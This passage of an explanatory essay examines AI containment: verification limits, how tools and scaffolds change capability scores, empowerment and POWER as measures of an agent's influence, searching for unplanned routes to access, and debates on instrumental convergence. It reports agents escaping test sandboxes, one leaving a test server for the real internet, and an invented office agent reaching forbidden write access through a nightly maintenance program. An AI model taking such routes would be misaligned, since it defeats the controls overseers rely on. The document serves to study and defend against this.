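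The proof also covers only the version of the software that was verified. If the company verifies the sorting program and later adds a fourth label that forwards a document by email, the proof doesn't cover the new version. Verifying the kernel doesn't verify the nightly program either. A verified kernel still meets its specification if it correctly allows the nightly program to change permissions and that program carries out the agent's instructions.

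Finally, the real connections have to match the ones in the theorem. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also describes how OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A proof about the flawed code might have exposed that flaw, but it would not have revealed that the other environment was connected to the internet.

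Real environments can offer actions that their designers didn't list, and O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) found in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that AI agents sometimes use them. The company therefore needs to inspect the running system as well as the proof. It can compare the live network connections, user accounts and scheduled programs with those in the theorem, and repeat the comparison whenever anyone changes the system.

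## Using affordances to say what a capability evaluation shows

Before the company connects a model to its office, it will probably read the results of a capability evaluation, a test of what an AI system can do. An evaluation records how often particular attempts succeeded in a particular set-up. Because its office will differ from that set-up, the company has to work out which results still apply.

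### Succeeding when it tries

Philosophers have long analysed ability with a conditional: someone can do a thing if they would succeed if they tried. Those who apply this analysis to AI models add that a model *M* can do *X* if there is some set of background conditions *B* under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. The background conditions include the prompt and the surrounding software. In symbols, *M* can do *X* if and only if, for some *B*,

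*P*(success | *M* tries to do *X* under *B*) ≥ *r*,

where *r* is the success rate that counts as reliable.

A model tries to do *X* if aiming at *X* is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't require it to have anything like a will. Testers can check this by varying the request. Suppose they ask for a settings file that grants write access to a certain folder. If the model is trying, the file should change when they name another folder, and should still do the same job when they only reword the request. A model that copies a file it memorized in training would fail the first check. Its original success would be a coincidence, and poor evidence of whether it can write the right file for other folders.

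The conditional also separates ability from willingness. If a model refuses 90 of 100 requests and writes a working file for the other ten, it scores 10% overall but succeeds every time it tries. For containment, though, a coincidental success matters as much as any other, because an agent that gains write access with a file it copied blindly still has that access.

Testers can establish that a model has an ability by observing it under one set of conditions, but to show that the model lacks the ability, they have to rule out every set. Anthropic's June 2026 release illustrates this with one model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 adds classifiers, separate AI systems that block its responses to requests about subjects such as cyberattacks. In Anthropic's tests of offensive cyber tasks, Fable 5 made no progress when the classifiers blocked its responses, though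 the tests did not include attempts to evade them. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Whether the model can attack computers therefore depends on its configuration, and Anthropic's system card, which reports the model's test results, names the configuration used in each evaluation.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

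A 2023 framework for auditors makes this dependence explicit. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, use "affordances" much as Stix and colleagues do, so internet access counts as one. They distinguish three sets of capabilities:

- absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances;
- contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has;
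- reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do with affordances it could eventually obtain from its present situation.

A model that could use a web browser but has no internet connection has the absolute capability to browse but not the contextual one. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate reachable capabilities with a model that can't add two six-digit numbers by itself but can browse to a calculator.

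These definitions can be written as functions of a system *s* and an environment *e*. Let *D*(*s*, *e*) be the set of things that *s* could do at once in *e*, using only what *e* already gives it. Then:

- Contextual(*s*, *e*) = *D*(*s*, *e*);
- Reachable(*s*, *e*) = the union of *D*(*s*, *e*′) over every *e*′ that *s* could bring about from *e*, including *e* itself;
- Absolute(*s*) = the union of *D*(*s*, *e*′) over every hypothetical environment *e*′.

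Affordances in Gibson's sense correspond to members of *D*(*s*, *e*), because they depend on both the agent and its surroundings. A containment claim concerns the reachable set. In the office, writing a settings file is a contextual capability. Editing the shared folder is reachable, but becomes a contextual capability only after the nightly program has run, so a test that ends at 5 p.m. would miss it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a system whose only connection is a terminal for talking to researchers might persuade them to give it internet access.

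The absolute set gives little information about the model. It allows "any hypothetical set of affordances", including a button that does the whole job, so any system that can press a button has almost every absolute capability. This is a fair warning about what a careless deployer might supply, but a more useful version would state a range of environments, for instance every combination of the tools that the company might install in the next year.

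Sharkey and colleagues count prompts as part of the system, so *s* itself changes when the office agent reads the document about settings files. The agent may then be able to do things that are not in the absolute set for its original prompt. The formula for reachable capabilities therefore has to account for changes in both *s* and *e*.

Sharkey and colleagues accepted that behavioural tests can't conclusively show that a system lacks an absolute capability. They hoped that studying a model's internal workings would eventually provide that evidence, but judged the methods of the time inadequate.

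### One model in three configurations

As an example with invented numbers, suppose testers build copies of the office and give one model 100 attempts in each of three configurations. Each attempt lasts a night and succeeds if the model gains write access to the shared folder.

| The model has | Successes | The company can conclude | It can't conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat with someone playing the administrator | 0 | With only this chat, the success rate is probably below 3% | That the model would fail if it could write files |
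| The chat and a folder to write in | 4 | The model can gain access if it can write files | That 4% is the most it would achieve with other tools |
| The chat, the folder and the shared documents | 70 | The model usually gains access if it can read these documents | How often it would succeed with email or other documents |

Even zero successes in 100 attempts is weaker evidence that an agent can't do a task than it seems. An agent with a true success rate of 2.9% would still fail all 100 attempts about one time in twenty. The same agent would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

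A model that succeeds at a task in an evaluation could normally also succeed in a deployment with more tools, since it could ignore the extra ones. A failure shows, at best, that the model would also fail with fewer tools. These rules describe what the model could do, but its actual score may fall when tools are added or rise when they are removed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) lists a case in which cutting an agent's tools from fifteen to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. Testers who switch on every tool therefore haven't necessarily tested the most dangerous configuration.

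Real differences between configurations can be as large as the invented ones. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that on 100 tasks involving PDFs, Fable 5 scored 29.8% without tools, 72.7% with an internal harness and 87.6% with tools for running Python code. Someone who saw only the first result would conclude that the model fails most such tasks.

### How much tools and software change a score

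How much tools improve performance varies by model. In scores listed by R&D World (2026) for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 10.8 percentage points, from 41.4% to 52.2%, and the stronger Mythos 5's by 5.5, from 59.0% to 64.5%. But a stronger model can also gain more. When Anthropic gave two models a place to keep notes while they played the card game Slay the Spire, the notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as that of the older Claude Opus 4.8.

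The software that runs a model, called a scaffold or harness, can matter just as much. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the results on one set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. They also report that on SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. This 9.5-point gap was almost twice the spread among six leading models in the standard scaffold.

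Some of this variation is noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on a customer service benchmark by 0.267, but that was a difference of four tasks out of 15, and noise alone could account for about two. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) has a better comparison, based on public results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The same model's scores in different scaffolds typically spanned 15.6 points, compared with 5.4 points for repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold.

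Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for long tasks and leading models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimates that the model matters much more. The study covers 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, but 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, which makes it hard to tell the two influences apart. Bulut therefore analyzed 35 runs in which every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold at least two models. In these runs, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. With so few runs, the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at the command line, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

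The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. Bulut's full data run from October 2023 to September 2026 and include agents that solved anything from 0.4% to 79.2% of the problems, so differences between models were bound to be large. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared just three recent open-weight models, each in the same three scaffolds, and the model still mattered more than the scaffold. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, the scaffold explained 0.3%, and the task itself explained 32%. Three models are too few to settle this, though the result counts against Zhang and colleagues' view. Some of their largest gaps may also reflect how much effort a developer put into fitting a scaffold to its own model.

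The company can't tell from any of these shares how much a scaffold would affect one forbidden act. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can strongly affect which tasks an agent solves without improving its overall score. The average can therefore stay the same while the one task that worries the company goes from impossible to easy. To judge the agent it is about to deploy, the company should test the model in the scaffold it will use.

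### Why an attempt failed

An attempt can fail because the environment didn't offer the action, because the model didn't detect that it was possible, or because the model lacked the skill to carry it out. All three kinds of failure may appear as a score of zero in a table of results.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* includes a clear case of the first. In two scaffolds, the agents and the grading software used different copies of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grading software then crashed. Those trials provide almost no evidence about the agents' skill at programming.

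Anthropic's system card describes a failure to notice from Mythos 5's work inside the company. The model risked disrupting a meeting without checking its memory, which contained a solution. The models tested on CreativityBench likewise missed uses of household objects when they had to ask for the descriptions. A lack of skill, by contrast, persists even when help is available. According to Anthropic, earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools, whereas Fable 5 finished it using only images of the screen.

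Testers can separate the causes by repeating the attempt with a little more help each time:

| Cause of failure | How to check | What could make the result out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The environment didn't offer the action | A person tries a known method through the agent's account, and it fails | A change to the office |
| The model didn't notice the action | The model succeeds once someone mentions that the route exists | A hint in an email or document |
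| The model lacked the skill | The model still fails after someone points out the route | A better model, fuller instructions or a tool that does the hard part |

In the invented office test, successes rose from 4 to 70 when the model could read the shared documents. From the relevant document, the model could learn that the nightly program exists and which file format it accepts, so it may have lacked either piece of information before. The testers could find out by removing the format from the document and rerunning the test. If successes fell back to about four, the model had needed the format.

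The difference matters for safety because a failure to notice can disappear without any change to the model or its tools. For example, a colleague might mention the nightly program in passing. But if the program ignores settings files, neither a hint nor a better model will help the agent use that route.

A single failure may have a different cause. The model might have refused. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that the wording might also have been ambiguous, or the grading software might have misread the answer. Testers need repeated attempts and the full logs to diagnose a failure.

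### When the terms change places

Other frameworks distinguish capability from affordance differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which helps organizations list the risks of their AI agents and choose controls. It defines capabilities as the actions, such as running code or searching the internet, that a system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has. This definition is close to Sharkey and colleagues' contextual capabilities.

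They cite Gaver and describe affordances as properties of the external environment that enable actions. Surprisingly, they then count the system's own design and components as affordances, including components such as its instructions, its memory and the language model itself.

Suppose the company replaces its model with one that programs much better and changes nothing else. Sharkey and colleagues would say that the system's absolute capabilities have grown and its affordances are the same. Khoo and colleagues would say that an affordance has changed, while the list of capabilities may still contain the same entry, "code execution". A manager who reads "no change in capabilities" could conclude that the upgrade needs no new tests.

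Khoo and colleagues have good reasons for listing actions. Many products let an agent search the web, and one set of controls for web searches is easier to maintain than a separate set for each product. Lay readers also understand risks that come from actions. But when the model and the office's access controls both count as affordances, the word no longer separates the agent from its environment. The framework's types of failure have a similar limitation. They usefully distinguish an agent's failure from a tool's malfunction, but "agent failure" covers both a model that overlooked a route and one that couldn't follow it.

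### Whether ordinary words would do

Researchers use "affordance" in incompatible ways, so evaluators might do better to write about tools and access. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) do almost that in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. They deliberately keep to existing terms and ask evaluators to report an "operational context", which covers how the testers accessed the system, its settings, extra tools, compute budget and, where relevant, hardware. Reporting these details gives another tester most of what they need to repeat the test.

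Ordinary words such as "tools" still need care. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, "with tools" on Humanity's Last Exam meant web search, fetching pages and running code, according to the notes in *Humanity's Last Exam*. It also meant something few readers would guess, software that condensed the model's working text every 50,000 tokens, for up to three million tokens in all.

A list of tools and access rights also describes only one side. It would be the same for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 when each had a place to keep notes, although the notes helped one far more than the other. It would also leave out the nightly program. *'Affordances' for Machine Learning* (Davis, 2022) adds that a technology can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. An office where the instructions urge the agent to fix permission problems itself is riskier than one that only allows it, even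 if both have the same tools.

These points support describing what a particular agent can do in a particular environment, but an evaluator can write that description without the word "affordance". For the invented test, the report could read: "With a folder to write in and the shared documents to read, this version of the model gained write access in 70 of 100 overnight attempts. No tester told it about the nightly program." The company can compare each part of that statement with its own office and see which parts to test again if the office is different.

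## Measuring power and finding unplanned routes to it

A capability evaluation covers only the tasks someone thought to test. The company might also want a general measure of how much its agent can influence the office, because such a measure could rise when the agent gains an affordance nobody had listed. Researchers have proposed two measures, empowerment and POWER, that need no list of tasks.

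### Empowerment

Empowerment treats an agent's actions as signals that it sends into the future. If someone who saw only the later state of the world could work out a lot about what the agent had done, the agent has a lot of influence. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, define the empowerment of a state *x* as the capacity of this channel:

*C*(*x*) = max *I*(*X*′; *A* | *x*).

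Here *A* is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and *X*′ is the resulting state. The mutual information *I* is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the actions.

Suppose the office agent can leave a document in any of four states by tomorrow morning, and always succeeds. Its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. It then finds that it can also have the nightly maintenance program switch on its write access. It can do this or not with each of the four document states, so there are now eight distinguishable outcomes and its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

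Unreliable actions add less to empowerment. If an administrator approves one in fifty requests for access, the choice between asking and not asking adds only about 0.011 bits. If the agent can send fifty independent requests, this rises to about 0.44 bits. Empowerment also does not measure how much an outcome matters. A reliable choice between two fonts adds a full bit, nearly a hundred times as much as a single request for access, so a low total does not show that an agent is safe.

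Counting actions gives the wrong answer, although it is much easier than calculating a maximum. Jung and colleagues imagine an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. Counting the actions gives log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, but they have only two distinct effects, so the empowerment is 1 bit. If the agent chose all 100 actions equally often, the mutual information would be below 0.1 bits, because the action with the different effect would be so rare. The maximum is reached when the agent chooses that action half the time. A working settings file is similarly rare among the enormous number of files an agent could write.

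Jung and colleagues count only the influence that an agent's own sensors can detect. For containment, *X*′ should be the state of the office whether or not the agent can observe it, since an agent can damage a folder that it can't read.

The standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can find the maximum if all the transition probabilities are known. It repeatedly shifts probability toward the actions with the most distinctive results. The computation required grows with the square of the number of action sequences, and an agent with six actions has about 60 million possible sequences of ten steps. If an agent acts by writing text, researchers have to estimate its influence from samples of its behaviour.

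### Estimating influence from behaviour

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) presents a method called EELMA, which starts from records of what an agent saw and did. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. EELMA then learns to score how well each later observation fits the agent's current observation and action together, and how well it fits the current observation alone. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action reveals about the future.

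They first tested the method on two text games where they could calculate the answer directly. In one, an agent moved around a small grid containing boxes. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, it moved four disks between three rods. The method's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct calculations. When the researchers varied the wording of the descriptions, direct counting made large errors because it treated each wording as a new state. Its typical error in the grid was 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for EELMA.

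The researchers proposed empowerment as a stand-in for general capability, but the evidence is mixed. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, they tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and a Qwen model. Estimated empowerment closely followed performance in three of the four domains, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. In the fourth, online shopping, the two were unrelated, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on moving around the site. On τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, larger Qwen models had higher empowerment on airline tasks and performed better. On retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the smaller models had higher empowerment. They made up many invalid commands, and EELMA counted the variety of error messages as influence.

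Song and colleagues call their quantity "effective empowerment". It differs from the definition of Jung and colleagues because it has no maximum. It measures the influence an agent exercises under its current policy, with each action weighted by how often the agent takes it. Suppose the agent starts each night without write access and always gains it if it writes a settings file. Treating each night as a single step gives these figures:

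| How often the agent writes the file | Effective empowerment | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One night in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 1 bit |
| Half of all nights | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Every night | 0 bits | 1 bit |

An agent that takes the forbidden route every night gets the same score as one that never takes it, because an action that never varies carries no information. A company that monitored only this score could miss the worst case.

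The estimate can also change even if the environment stays the same. Removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced effective empowerment in the grid from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the boxes and the permitted moves were the same. A better prompt could therefore raise a low estimate, just as it could raise a low capability score. Song and colleagues say their measure does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, which would include much of what the office agent could achieve by persuading the administrator.

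### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Each goal is a reward function *R*, which assigns a reward to every state. Write *V*(*s*, *R*) for the most discounted reward that any policy can expect when it starts in state *s*. The average of *V*(*s*, *R*) over many goals is the average optimal value of *s*, and POWER is an adjusted version of it:

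POWER(*s*) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[*V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)].

E is the average over goals, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If an agent can go straight to any of *k* states and stay there, its POWER is the expected highest of *k* such rewards, which is *k* / (*k* + 1). An agent that has been shut down can only stay in one state, so its POWER is ½. POWER is 0.8 with four possible final states and about 0.89 with eight. The same change from four outcomes to eight raised empowerment from 2 bits to 3.

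Empowerment requires someone to choose how many steps ahead to look, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which the result depends on whether that number is odd or even. POWER avoids this by discounting, but it needs a distribution over goals. The choice of distribution can reverse the ranking of states. For example, if the only goal considered is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

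Both measures can also count actions that an agent doesn't know how to find. Some policy always buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define a version of POWER relative to the policies an agent knows about. In their example there are five final states, and reaching two of them takes one exact action out of an astronomical number. With rewards spread evenly as before, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of ½, one that has learned to reach the three easy states has ¾, and one that can reach all five has 5/6. The environment is the same for all three. The office agent could gain power in the same way by reading the document that explains settings files.

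### Why an incomplete model understates power

If a model leaves out some of an agent's actions but describes the rest correctly, neither measure can be too high. Let *A* be the actions in the model and *B* the full set.

- For empowerment, any way of assigning probabilities to the actions in *A* is also a way of assigning them to *B*, with zero for the missing ones. The maximum over *B* therefore can't be lower than the maximum over *A*.
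- For POWER, any policy that uses only *A* is still available to an agent with *B*. The best policy for each goal is therefore at least as good with *B*, and so is the average over all goals.

In the example with the document, a modeller who overlooked the settings file would calculate 2 bits instead of 3.

Merging outcomes can't raise empowerment either. Suppose the modeller records what state the document is in but not whether the agent has write access. Write *f*(*X*′) for this coarser outcome. The information in the detailed outcome splits into two parts:

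*I*(*A*; *X*′) = *I*(*A*; *f*(*X*′)) + *I*(*A*; *X*′ | *f*(*X*′)).

The last term is the information the agent's actions give about the differences that merging has hidden, which in the example is the missing bit. Mutual information is never negative, so *I*(*A*; *f*(*X*′)) is at most *I*(*A*; *X*′) however the agent chooses its actions, and the maximum of the first is therefore at most the maximum of the second.

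This result does not carry over to POWER. Suppose an agent has two actions, and each leads with equal probability to one of two final states, all four of them distinct. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent's POWER is about 0.62, because each action yields an expected reward equal to the average of two states' rewards. If the modeller merges each pair into one state with a single reward drawn the same way, POWER rises to about 0.67.

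The proof for empowerment also covers only the states at the end of the period. If the modeller merges states that the agent passes through, such as "file saved, program running" and "file saved, program off", the model may show a route from both states when only the first has one. Wrong transition probabilities can also make either measure too high, for instance if the modeller doesn't know that a filter blocks the file.

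If the modeller has made no mistakes of those kinds, the empowerment calculated from an incomplete model is a lower bound on the agent's influence, but showing that the agent is contained requires an upper bound. The company could instead group all outcomes into two, access and no access. In a complete model, a contained agent has zero empowerment over those two outcomes. But empowerment would also be zero if the administrator gave everyone access regardless of what they did, so the company also has to check the probability of access.

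### Routes that pass through new affordances

An agent's reachable capabilities include what it could do with affordances it would first have to obtain, so an action that achieves little by itself can be a step toward one that achieves a lot. Calculating empowerment can sometimes identify these steps. Jung and colleagues calculated it three steps ahead for the taxi problem, which researchers later used to test affordance sets. The taxi generally had more empowerment in the centre of the grid than in the corners. Although nothing in the program marked passengers as important, empowerment also rose where a passenger was waiting and on squares up to two steps away, because picking up the passenger gave the taxi a new way to change the world.

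The passenger made no difference from further away because the calculation looked only three steps ahead. Similarly, a test that ends at 5 p.m. misses what the nightly program does.

Song and colleagues tested the idea on a language model agent by removing the automatic login from a simulated shop's administration site. The agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in before it could do its tasks. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, but failed without that memory. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. The negative figure is a side effect of the approximation. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, probably because a username is useless without its password. A monitor based on this measure might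 therefore flag a route only at its last step.

In 40% of the same study's runs on the simulated version of Reddit, the Qwen model left the test server and went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues had not planned this route, and they treat it as a distortion because it raised the model's empowerment without helping it do its tasks. For someone checking containment, it would be the most important result in the study, because the test environment did afford access to the internet and the high score reflected that.

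The company doesn't have to wait for an agent to stumble on a route, because a computer can search a model for one. The search works like the closure calculation for combined agents, adding whatever becomes possible until it finds nothing new. Suppose the model contains four facts:

1. The agent can read an old setup guide.
2. The guide includes the password to a test account.
3. The test account can edit the nightly program.
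4. The nightly program can change permissions.

Four different people might have recorded these facts, each thinking their own was harmless. The search combines them and finds a route to write access that nobody planned. Ten actions allow a trillion sequences of twelve steps, but the search doesn't have to try them all. If the model has 5,000 states, the search needs to check at most 50,000 combinations of state and action.

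The model can have gaps. If nobody has recorded that the guide contains a password, the search goes no further than the agent reading the guide. Running agents in a copy of the office could reveal the missing fact, since one of them might use the password. The company could then add the fact to the model and search again.

### Whether an agent would take the route

An agent won't necessarily take a route to power just because one exists. In his instrumental convergence thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that intelligent agents with very different goals would probably pursue some of the same things, such as resources and self-preservation, because these help achieve almost any goal. Others have made the same argument about power.

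Turner and colleagues proved a version of it for optimal policies. They take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If one part of an environment contains a copy of another part plus further options, then under certain conditions at least as many shuffles favour the larger part as favour the smaller one. For example, suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up in a shutdown state or any of three others, each with a different reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 shuffles, so the other 18 favour staying on.

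However, a path with more POWER isn't always better for most goals. In another of their examples, one path keeps three final states open and a second keeps only two of them. The first path has more POWER, but it takes longer to reach the two states that both paths share, so the second is better for two-thirds of goals. Turner and colleagues also caution that trained agents are rarely optimal, and that these results don't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

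In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that such theorems fall well short of showing that AI would disempower humanity. That conclusion requires a wide range of agents to pursue power to a catastrophic degree, which does not follow from power being useful. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it, even with no risk of being caught. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are more sympathetic to the thesis, also accept that AIs might want power, but not enough to seek human extinction.

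One of Thorstad's objections is to how the theorem counts states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. Either this is an easy solution to the problem of agents avoiding shutdown, or a sensible agent would regard all of Dreamland as much the same as being shut down, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent would do. The objection is strong because the number of states depends on how finely a modeller divides up the world.

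Thorstad also argues that we can learn little from shuffled goals about an agent whose goals come from training. Someone who helps an old lady across the street, when they could have robbed her, isn't merely lucky to have the right preferences. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would greatly increase the number of shuffles that favour crime, but it would hardly change what this person does. A reply to this argument has to address whether training reliably produces the goals that designers intend. Thorstad is fairly optimistic that it does, and as evidence asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer quickly. It refused. This shows that a model can recognize an obvious harm when asked about it, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task.

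Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and still finds little support for the usual list of convergent goals. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI that only wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first. In a single decision between two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either. Gallow does find biases toward leaving less to chance, preserving one's desires, and having more choices later. The first can be small. In one example with three options, the option that leaves the least to chance has a 38% probability of being best, compared with 29% for the one that leaves the most. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes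 the second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Tarsney (2025) defends a qualified yes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He treats what a position offers an agent as a set of probability distributions over final outcomes. One position gives the agent more power than another if its set contains everything in the other's set and something more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the more powerful position, and would even accept a small risk to reach it.

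But many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, and an agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents with random goals unless we know more about how those goals arise.

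Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both find that agents with random goals would tend to favour keeping more choices open, and both accept that the drawbacks can outweigh this. They differ mainly in emphasis, with Gallow stressing that power rarely comes without drawbacks and Tarsney that agents with most goals would be tempted by near-absolute power if they had a good chance of getting it. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI agents will have anything like random goals, or that their goals will be hard to align with human values.

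Asking the administrator for access takes the office agent time and may arouse suspicion, so it closes off some options as it opens others. Writing a settings file has almost none of these drawbacks, and afterwards the agent can still do everything it could do before. Tarsney's result therefore applies best to unplanned routes that attract little notice.

A containment claim covers every option the agent has, so it doesn't depend on who is right. An agent can take one of these routes without having a general tendency to seek power. In the login experiment, GPT-4o looked for a password because its assigned tasks required one. If the company asks its agent to correct a document in the shared folder, write access is useful for that task, whatever agents with random goals would do.
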